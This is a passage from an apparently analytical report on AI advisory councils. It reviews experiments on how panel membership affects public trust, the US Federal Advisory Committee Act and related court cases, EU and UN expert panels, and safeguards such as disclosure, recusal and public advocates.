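Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision-making*, studied a situation closer to that of an AI advisory body. 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 company leaders each read one of five versions of a fictional article about a European agency that wanted to require organic packaging for all food. The versions differed only in whom the agency had consulted. The table shows how acceptable readers found the procedure, on a scale from 0 to 1.

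| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of consumer groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Anyone who wanted to comment | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| A committee of business and consumer groups | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Citizens were no more accepting when a committee of only business groups was consulted than when nobody was. The mixed committee raised acceptance by about 0.17, or roughly one step on each of the seven-point questions that make up the scale. It also raised acceptance more than the open consultation did, although Beyers and Arras had expected the reverse, possibly because readers knew which interests were on the committee but could only guess who had answered an open call.

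Company leaders also rated the mixed committee highest, but the sample was so small that its lead over a business-only committee could be due to chance. Only 4.4 per cent of the leaders invited took part. Still, nothing in the result suggests that companies resent sharing a committee with consumer groups.

Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, used larger and more representative samples of over 3,000 people in each of Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about parliamentary hearings on tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars and on limits to sugar in drinks. Some hearings had equal numbers of business groups and environmental or consumer groups, some had more of one kind, and some had neither.

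On a five-point legitimacy scale, a hearing with neither business groups nor environmental or consumer groups scored 0.95 points lower than one with equal numbers of both. A hearing with more business groups scored 0.49 lower, and one with more environmental or consumer groups 0.33 lower. A business-dominated hearing therefore scored much higher than one with neither, whereas in Belgium a business-only committee had gained nothing. The results probably differ because Rasmussen and Reher's lopsided hearings still included some groups from the other side. If so, a single union member on a council of executives would gain the government some legitimacy, but less than equal numbers would.

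Rasmussen and Reher also asked British and American participants what they thought of each kind of group. Which side dominated made little difference to participants who saw business as about as rich and as representative of society as the other groups, but it made a large difference, of 0.8 to 1 point, to those who saw business as much richer or much less representative. People may well see AI developers this way, given their size and the distrust of their leaders, so a developer-heavy panel could lower trust more than a panel of soft drink makers would.

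Nobody can yet quantify how much membership changes public trust. Rozas and Pérez-Durán, in *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, varied the stakeholders on the management board and ethics committee of a hypothetical European AI regulator and asked 1,200 people in Spain which version they trusted. Leidorf-Tidå and König (2026), in *Designing for trust*, ran a similar experiment on stakeholder involvement in Lithuania, the Netherlands, Romania and Sweden. Both are conference papers whose abstracts describe the design but give no results.

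### When people dislike the decision

Rasmussen and Reher had asked people beforehand whether they supported each policy. People who strongly supported the decision rated the process about 0.65 points higher than people who strongly opposed it. That gap is larger than the drop in ratings from a business-heavy hearing but smaller than the drop from inviting nobody, so who took part still matters to people who oppose the decision.

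A favourable decision did not make up for exclusion either. People objected to business groups dominating a hearing about as much as before, even when the environmental or consumer groups got the policy they wanted. The rating was about 0.85 points lower when business dominated and only business got its way than when the hearing was equal and the decision suited both sides. A government that wrote strict AI rules with a panel of developers might therefore get less credit for them than it expected.

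It is much less clear that membership makes people accept a decision they dislike, which political scientists call losers' consent. In Belgium, the choice of committee changed what citizens thought of the procedure but had no direct effect on whether they accepted the packaging rule. Most accepted it anyway, with average acceptance of about 0.71, which left less room for an increase than a more divisive policy would.

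Beyers and Arras found a sign of an indirect effect. Right-wing citizens tended to dislike the rule, but those who thought well of the procedure disliked it less. Among the most right-wing, predicted acceptance was 0.80 for people with a high opinion of the procedure and 0.36 for those with a low one. They do not claim that this is cause and effect, since people who like a rule may judge the procedure more favorably as a result.

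Other research is mixed. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues concluded from many experiments that people's acceptance of a decision depends far more on whether they like the outcome than on the procedure. But Rasmussen and Reher cite laboratory studies in which students read about a fictional advisory body on storing carbon dioxide underground. The students were more willing to accept its decision when both industry and environmental groups had a voice.

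*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) tested a way to make decisions seem more legitimate without changing who has a seat. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of a policy question, and an interactive display showed these next to the predicted level of support. In a randomised experiment, all 181 participants were shown decisions that went against their own preferences. Those who used the display found the decisions more legitimate and understood other people's views better. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a council could seem more legitimate if it published the experiences its members heard about, as well as the members' names.

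### Trust in a bad policy

In the experiments on panels and hearings, researchers described the same policy to people while changing who had taken part. Any gain in trust therefore came from the change in membership, and a bad policy would presumably have gained trust too. For example, *All Male Panels?*, by Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo, reports that people, especially men, saw decisions that went against women's interests as more legitimate when the panel had equal numbers of women and men.

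An AI council might recommend letting employers monitor staff more closely, even though its one union member voted against it. A news story saying the council "included labour" may still make the recommendation more acceptable to the public. Beyers and Arras describe it as a "disturbing implication" of their work that officials and the media could manipulate people in this way.

People can reasonably use a group's membership to decide whether to trust it, because they can't read every report, and including someone with a reason to object is a fair sign that the group at least heard the objections. If mixed panels give better advice on average, as some of the evidence from drug committees and economic models suggests, the trust will often be deserved. But a government that knows people judge groups this way can gain their trust by appointing a union official who rarely objects to anything.

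Members can partly protect themselves against this by dissenting publicly or leaving. In October 2018 the entrepreneur Saadia Muzaffar resigned from a panel that advised Waterfront Toronto, a public development agency, on a project to build a high-tech district, led by a sister company of Google. In her resignation letter, she accused the agency of apathy about public trust. Threatening to resign works best for members whose departure would make the news, and it is hard for a member to use the threat more than once.

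### A seat that changes nothing

Critics have long argued that including people without giving them influence is merely symbolic. Sherry Arnstein, a former US government adviser, made the classic version of this argument in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), which ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens get. She classed three of them as tokenism: informing people, consulting them and "placation". Her example of placation was putting a few hand-picked poor residents on a board where the usual powerholders could outvote them.

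*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), a review of guidance that recommends participation in AI, found 16 organisations that expected involving stakeholders to increase public understanding and trust. One of them, the research institute Data & Society, reasoned that "people trust processes they understand and influence". *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that participation helps only where representation is credible, ordinary people can follow the reasons for a decision, and review "has teeth".

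*Lost in Translation* (2025) examined public consultations on AI models that anyone can download in the United States, a roadmap for ethical AI in Colombia, and responsible AI in Australia. It concludes that the three governments did little to reach a wide range of people or to respond to what they heard.

New York City had the same problem with a task force of officials, academics and advocates, which it set up in 2018 to recommend rules for the city's automated decision systems. The members had time, but in April 2019 two of them testified that the city had given them no details of the systems it was using, so they couldn't examine what they were supposed to advise on. The task force published a report of mostly general recommendations that November, and a group of outside researchers and advocates responded with its own report.

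Van de Walle, who studies public management, and a co-author began from the observation that officials are reluctant to use citizens' input when few people take part or the participants are unrepresentative. They tested this by presenting public officials with hypothetical cases of public participation. Such reluctance can be sensible, but it can also reinforce itself, because people who expect officials to ignore them have less reason to take part.

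The evidence is mixed on what happens to trust when people speak and nothing changes. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a task and a target. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to matter, and some not at all. Those who spoke too late thought the procedure less fair than those who spoke beforehand, but fairer than those who never spoke, so being heard seems to have some value even when it changes nothing.

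Studies of politics are less encouraging. In *Voice Is Not Enough* (2008), Stacy Ulbig found that having a say increased people's trust in government mainly when they believed they had some influence. In the Belgian experiment on citizens' assemblies, politicians lost more support by ignoring all of an assembly's recommendations than by never consulting one.

The difference may come from what people expected. The students had no reason to think an experimenter would take their advice, while an assembly or council exists to give advice. A government that plans to use little of a council's advice would probably lose less trust if it described the council's role modestly.

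### Bodies that few people have heard of

As with citizens' assemblies, people in an experiment know who took part only because the researchers have told them. In a pilot study by Beyers and Arras, one version of the article didn't say whether the agency had consulted anybody, and many readers complained that they couldn't answer the questions without knowing. Most of the public similarly doesn't know who takes part in a real AI council.

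Even a large effect on public acceptance becomes small across a whole population when few people hear about a committee's membership. In Belgium, citizens' acceptance was 0.16 higher for a mixed committee than for a business-only one. If one Canadian in 20 learned that the prime minister had added union and consumer members to his national council, and each reacted as the Belgians did, average acceptance in Canada would rise by 0.008, too little for a poll to detect.

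Real news may also have less effect on the people it reaches than experiments suggest. In *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?* (2010), Jason Barabas and Jennifer Jerit compared the effects of survey experiments with those of actual news coverage of the same policies. The experiments produced larger changes, and the news coverage mainly changed the views of people who were likely to have seen it.

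People probably hear more about lopsided panels than balanced ones, because balanced panels are less newsworthy. The Federal Reserve's task force on jobs, for example, drew a letter from senators and press coverage for having three technology figures as its leaders. A lopsided panel may therefore lose a government more trust than a balanced one would gain it. No experiment has tested this, but if true, it would give a government a reason to avoid an obviously one-sided panel even if it expected a balanced one to gain it no trust.

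Members of real panels also have reputations, unlike the unnamed "business groups" in an invented article. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, signed the White House accord, and a December 2025 national survey by Navigator Research found that 31 per cent of Americans viewed him favourably and 52 per cent unfavourably. A famous and unpopular member could reduce trust in a panel more than an unknown executive with the same interests would, while a well-liked scientist might restore some of it. Real panels are also associated with a particular president or prime minister, and many voters will judge them by that alone.

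Researchers could run an inexpensive survey experiment on how a real council's membership affects trust. They could give a random half of a Canadian sample the names and current posts of the members of the National Council on Artificial Intelligence, then ask everyone how much they would trust its advice. Giving a further group the same list and telling them that the council had added two union members would measure the effect of the change that critics want.

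Membership probably affects trust most among people who follow these bodies for work, such as union officials, trade association staff, campaigners and specialist reporters. They know who has a seat, and some of them decide whether to tell thousands of members that a policy is fair. Among the experiments on panels and hearings cited here, only the Belgian one, with its 228 company leaders, included anyone like them.

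## Rules that are meant to keep advice balanced

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires advisory bodies to have balanced membership and to work in the open, so critics of many federal panels can go to court. The Act exempts the Federal Reserve, so the senators who thought its jobs task force was lopsided could only write a letter about it.

### What the 1972 Act requires

The current text is in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023). Together with its regulations, it takes an official who wants outside advice through five steps:

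1. Check whether the Act applies. It covers any committee, council, task force or similar group that the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, unless every member is a full-time or permanent part-time federal employee.
2. File a charter that states the group's purpose and duties. The group can't meet until then.
3. Choose members who are "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the work to be done. The official must also prevent undue influence by special interests or by whoever makes the appointments.
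4. Announce each meeting in the Federal Register at least 15 days ahead and open it to the public, with a federal officer present. Officials can close a session for reasons such as protecting classified information or trade secrets.
5. Let the public see the group's records and drafts.

Committee charters go to Congress and the Library of Congress as well as to the agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, so outsiders can find out what a committee is supposed to do. A committee can be balanced without having equal numbers from each group. One on battery chemistry may need only chemists, while one on AI in hiring would struggle to justify having only employers as members.

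### Two sets of ethics rules

Other laws set the ethics rules for members, and they treat experts and representatives differently. An expert who serves for up to 130 days a year usually becomes a "special government employee". These experts must report their finances to the agency, and they commit a crime if they take part, without a waiver, in certain matters that affect their own financial interests. Neither rule applies to representatives, because a union official or a trade association's lawyer is expected to favour the people who sent them.

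The rule for experts covers "particular matters", which include decisions aimed at a small, identifiable group but not broad policy. A company founder could therefore advise on science education without a waiver, but might need one to advise on audits for frontier developers, since so few companies build frontier models.

The difference gives agencies a reason to mislabel people. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that some agencies were appointing experts as representatives. Those experts were not subject to the conflict-of-interest review, even though the agencies wanted the experts' own judgement rather than anyone else's views.

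President Obama tried a blunter rule in 2010, when he told agencies to stop appointing registered lobbyists to advisory committees. Lobbyists who wanted seats on trade committees sued. In 2014 the administration narrowed the ban to people serving as individuals, so a company or union could again send a lobbyist to represent it. That distinction is sensible, provided the public can see which members serve as individuals and which represent an organization.

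### Meetings and bodies outside the Act

The Act exempts committees that the Central Intelligence Agency sets up or uses. It also exempts those of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence if the director finds that they cannot comply for national security reasons. A separate law lets the secretary of homeland security exempt that department's committees.

Officials can also avoid the Act by asking guests for individual advice. In 1993 a federal appeals court, ruling on a health care task force led by Hillary Clinton, held that the Act applies only when people advise as a group. An official can ask each of ten chief executives in the same room for an opinion, as long as nobody asks for a joint recommendation.

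In 2005 the same court widened the gap by ruling that an outsider counts as a member of a group only with a vote or, if the group works by consensus, a veto. The case concerned an energy policy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney. Its formal members were all officials, but environmentalists and a conservative watchdog group argued that energy lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice. Under the ruling, lobbyists could attend and argue without bringing the task force under the Act.

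### The 2026 task force and its meetings with companies

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force would be exempt if all its members were full-time or permanent part-time officials. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who will lead its study of risks according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026), may not meet that condition. If he has a vote and isn't such an official, the exemption doesn't apply. The White House could avoid the problem by letting him run the study without a vote.

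Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force and might try to use the security exemption as another defence, but that exemption covers committees of his office, and this one reports to the president. The government could also say that much of the work is not advice. Reuters reports that a working group led by Clayton and the national cyber director will oversee the accord, and that Emil Michael will develop ways for developers to warn the government of breaches. The task force's report on risks and federal responsibilities looks more like advice than the rest of its work.

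The meeting with the six signatory companies on 3 December probably falls outside the Act. According to Political Wire, the companies agreed to deadlines for their own actions, and a promise isn't a recommendation to the government. Their plan to meet regularly and set standards is closer to giving advice, because officials may later adopt those standards. But in 1989 the Supreme Court read the Act narrowly and held that it did not cover a lawyers' association committee that the Justice Department routinely consulted about judges. A group that the companies create and run would probably be exempt for the same reason.

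The Act would apply if the task force gave company staff a vote on one of its three committees, which deal with incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, because the Act covers subgroups as well as whole bodies. Under the present arrangement, the companies can influence the task force in private and at length, and neither unions nor consumer groups have a legal right to attend or to read the minutes.

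PCAST, the science council that is studying AI risk for the task force, does meet the Act's definition because it has members from outside government. But critics could have trouble forcing a change in its company-heavy membership. Suits over balance usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge agencies in court, and the Supreme Court has held that this law doesn't apply to the president. Critics could more easily win access to the council's papers.

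### How far courts enforce balance

Judges have often refused to decide whether a committee is balanced, because the Act doesn't say which points of view count. Walters found in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act* that courts generally either declined to review the question or deferred heavily to the agency. In a 1989 case, consumer groups wanted a consumer advocate on a committee about bacteria in food. They lost on appeal. One of the three judges thought courts had no standard to apply, another thought the committee was already balanced, and the third would have ruled for the groups.

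Some plaintiffs have won. In 1999 a federal judge in Seattle ordered the US trade representative to put at least one environmentalist on each of two committees that advised on trade in wood and paper. The order was easy to write because environmental interests had no representation on either committee.

The same was true of a commission on policing that William Barr, then attorney general, set up in January 2020. *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes 18 members, all current or former law enforcement officials. None had a background in criminal defence, civil rights or community organisations, although Barr had written that the commission needed to hear from such people. The commission filed no charter and did not announce any of its hearings in the Federal Register.

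The Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, sued that April. The government argued that the Act did not apply, because it exempts meetings between federal officials and elected state and local officers about programmes they run together. It hardly tried to defend the membership as balanced. Judge John Bates rejected the exemption argument, noting among other things that private citizens had joined in the hearings. On 1 October he ordered the commission to stop until it complied.

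By the time the court ruled for the fund, the commission had already sent Barr its draft report, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Judge rules federal law enforcement commission violates law* (2020). Barr published the final report in December without adding any civil rights members, but with a court-ordered notice that the commission had broken the law. The fund did not win its claim about inappropriate influence, or the release of some more documents, until February 2021, according to U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr* (2021). The court faulted the commission's imbalance but did not give anyone outside law enforcement a part in writing the advice.

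In a more recent case, a judge went further. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, replaced all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines, and medical groups sued. In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy blocked 13 of the new appointees. He found that at most six of the 15 current members had meaningful experience with vaccines.

Murphy had a standard to apply because the committee's own charter lists the expertise its members must have. A charter for an AI council could do the same for interests, for example by requiring one member who represents employees and another who represents patients. Without such a list, a judge has to invent one. In December 2025, however, the General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, cut regulations that the statute did not require, including the duty to write a plan for balancing each committee's membership.

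The vaccine ruling may not survive appeal. *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026) reports that at a hearing in October, the chief appeals judge said Murphy had not explained why blocking the appointees was legally justified. In its *Defendants Reply re Motion for Stay* (2026), the government argues that the medical groups had no right to sue over the appointments and that an appointment is not the kind of final decision a court can review. If the appeals court accepts either argument, unions and patient groups will find it much harder to challenge an AI panel.

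### Separating interests from expertise in Europe and at the UN

The US Act lets an agency mix representatives and experts on one committee, while the EU's AI Act puts them in separate bodies. Article 67 creates an advisory forum of stakeholders, and Article 68 creates a scientific panel whose members must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or models. The United Nations General Assembly also created a scientific panel in August 2025.

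| | EU advisory forum | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Industry, start-ups, small businesses, civil society and academia, plus five permanent members | Up to 60 scientific and technical experts | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity |
| Who chooses them | European Commission | European Commission, after an open call | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list after an open call |
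| Balance required | Commercial and non-commercial interests; large and small firms | Gender and geography | Gender and geography; at most two people per nationality or employer |
| Company ties | Allowed | Not allowed with AI providers | Allowed, but members must disclose conflicts |
| Main task | Advise the Commission and the board of national governments | Warn of risks from general-purpose models and help to assess them | Publish a yearly summary of the evidence |

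The forum's permanent members are the EU agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and the standards organisations CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. CEN and CENELEC run the AI standards committee on which most members came from companies and consultancies, so industry has an indirect voice on the forum as well as its own seats. The Commission chooses the other members, so it decides which of its critics sit on the forum.

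More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN panel. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the 40 people the secretary-general had nominated by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation said the panel went beyond the UN's authority. The members include Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on Canada's national council; the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa; Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer from the United States; and Song Haitao and Wang Jian from China.

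Separate bodies make members' roles clearer. The EU's scientific panel doesn't have to treat a developer's employee as neutral, and members of the forum can keep their mandates. The drawback is that people with opposing interests don't test the scientists' conclusions as they form, and the scientists may not be there to correct a lobbyist. The EU's independence rule also excludes many of the people who know frontier models best, while the UN can appoint them. The EU can still learn from them by questioning them, as American drug committees question a company's staff.

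### Disclosure

Publishing members' interests is the cheapest safeguard, and the theory of opposed advisers assumes that officials know each adviser's bias. But disclosure can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar up close each suggested a figure.

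When the experimenters paid advisers for accurate guesses, the advisers' suggestions averaged about $16.50. When they paid advisers for high guesses and kept this secret, the average rose to about $20. When the guessers knew how their adviser was paid, it rose to about $24. The guessers discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but by less than the suggestions had risen, so they guessed higher than people who hadn't been told. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate once the guessers had been warned, or may have raised their suggestions to offset the discount they expected.

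The volunteers could not check the advice or ask anyone else, but a minister who learns that a council member owns shares in a developer can consult someone else or leave the member out. Disclosure can also discourage people from taking on conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and more declined when they would have had to disclose it. A public register is therefore mainly useful before appointments, when candidates can still sell their shares and governments can choose other people.

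### Recusal

Committee members can step aside from questions in which they have an interest, but few do. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings*, examined 221 meetings. At least one voting member or consultant disclosed a conflict at 73 per cent of them, yet only 1 per cent of committee members were recused. Excluding the votes of members with conflicts would have made most results less favourable to the drug under review but would not have reversed any majority.

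That calculation keeps everyone else's vote fixed, so it misses any influence that members with conflicts had on the discussion. It also concerns one drug at a time. On an AI council, half the agenda may affect every developer, and an investor who steps aside from all of it has little left to do. Recusal suits narrow decisions, such as which company gets a subsidy, but on general questions, seating someone with the opposite interest helps more.

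### Waiting periods before industry jobs

Waiting periods apply mainly to the officials who receive advice, since most outside advisers already have other jobs. *Revolving Door Laws and State Public Utility Commissioners* (Marc Law and Cheryl Long, 2011) compared American states with and without such limits on the commissioners who regulate electricity and telephone companies. Commissioners in states with limits were less likely to move to private employers afterwards, but they also had less expertise and served shorter terms. The states may have differed in other ways, but the result fits Tabakovic and Wollmann's warning that limits put off talented people.

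Officials seem to care a good deal about their later jobs. Some US restrictions on those jobs apply only above a certain salary, and Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found in *Closing the Revolving Door* that an unusual number of federal employees earn just below that threshold. In agencies with wide powers over well-paid industries, about a third of the regulators concerned gave up around 5 per cent of their possible pay to stay under it. A government that wants people who understand frontier models would probably do better with a short waiting period and higher salaries than with a long ban.

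### Money for groups that can't afford to take part

From 1975 the Federal Trade Commission could pay people to take part in some of its rulemaking if they represented an interest that would otherwise go unheard and couldn't afford the cost. Business critics complained that the agency's staff were funding groups that shared the staff's views, and Congress eventually repealed the programme.

California's utility regulator avoids part of that problem by paying groups after they take part in a case. A group can claim its costs if it shows financial hardship and the regulator finds that it made a substantial contribution to the decision. Utility customers fund these payments through their bills. But the group must find the money for lawyers and experts in the meantime, so the scheme suits established organisations better than new ones. For an AI council, the sums would be small. Paying a nurses'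 organisation for one expert's time would cost less than a single developer spends on lobbying in a month, and would help the organisation prepare for meetings, without which a seat is of little use.

### Public advocates

Most American states have an official whose job is to argue for residential customers when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector* (Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller, 2014) examines rate decisions from 1980 to 2007. In states with an advocate, regulators allowed companies a return on shareholders' money a little under half a percentage point lower than in states without one. States that create advocates may already be tougher on utilities, but this is some of the best evidence for any safeguard because it covers what regulators decided, not just who took part.

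The advocate has staff, access to the company's accounts and a right to appear in every case, none of which an ordinary council member has. The advocate's clients are also easy to identify, and most want a lower bill. An AI advocate would have to choose between a patient who wants a new diagnostic tool quickly and a nurse who wants it tested longer. A government could make this easier by appointing advocates for narrower groups, such as patients or job applicants.

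### A duty to answer in writing

The 1972 Act contains a little-noticed duty of this kind. Within a year of receiving a public report from a presidential advisory committee, the president or his delegate must tell Congress how he proposes to act on each recommendation, or why he will not act. If PCAST publishes its study of AI risk early in 2027, the president could respond as late as 2028, long after the task force is due to report.

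A shorter deadline is practical. The US transportation secretary must reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. The board reports that recipients of all kinds have adopted more than 80 per cent of its recommendations. The duty to reply can't fully explain that rate, because many recipients are companies it doesn't bind, and a recommendation that follows a plane crash gets attention anyway. Officials can also reply at length and change nothing, as Love found with public comments. But a written refusal gives a dissenting member or a reporter something to examine, and it takes an official a few days to write.

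### Delay, size and disputes over who speaks

Balanced appointments take time. The vaccine committee's old procedure, with a public call, letters of recommendation and checks for conflicts, took about two years, while the White House gave its AI task force 120 days. A lawsuit can stop a body's work altogether. Woodward and Zorn (2026), in *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule*, complained for the government that one judge had "frozen the architecture of the national immunization system". Raymond reports that by early October the vaccine committee had not met since the ruling and had cancelled two meetings. Kennedy's choice of members caused the suit, but the delay affects patients and doctors who had no part in it.

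Adding a seat for each missing interest also makes a body bigger. In a two-hour meeting, 13 members have about nine minutes each, and 22 have between five and six. If the body works by consensus, its advice also gets weaker. If each member independently has a 5 per cent chance of rejecting a strong recommendation, all 13 accept it about half the time, and all 22 about a third of the time. Majority votes with published dissents avoid this, though they show a minister how divided the council is.

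Finally, somebody has to decide who speaks for whom. A government that reserves a seat for "civil society" will usually choose the organisation itself, and may prefer an agreeable one. It can let the groups elect their own member, but then it has to decide which groups get a vote, and well-funded groups can create allied ones to gain more votes. Members of unions and professional bodies can vote out a poor representative, but nobody can vote out one who speaks for future patients or for people whose job applications an algorithm has rejected. A court that orders a government to add such a representative can't say whom to appoint.
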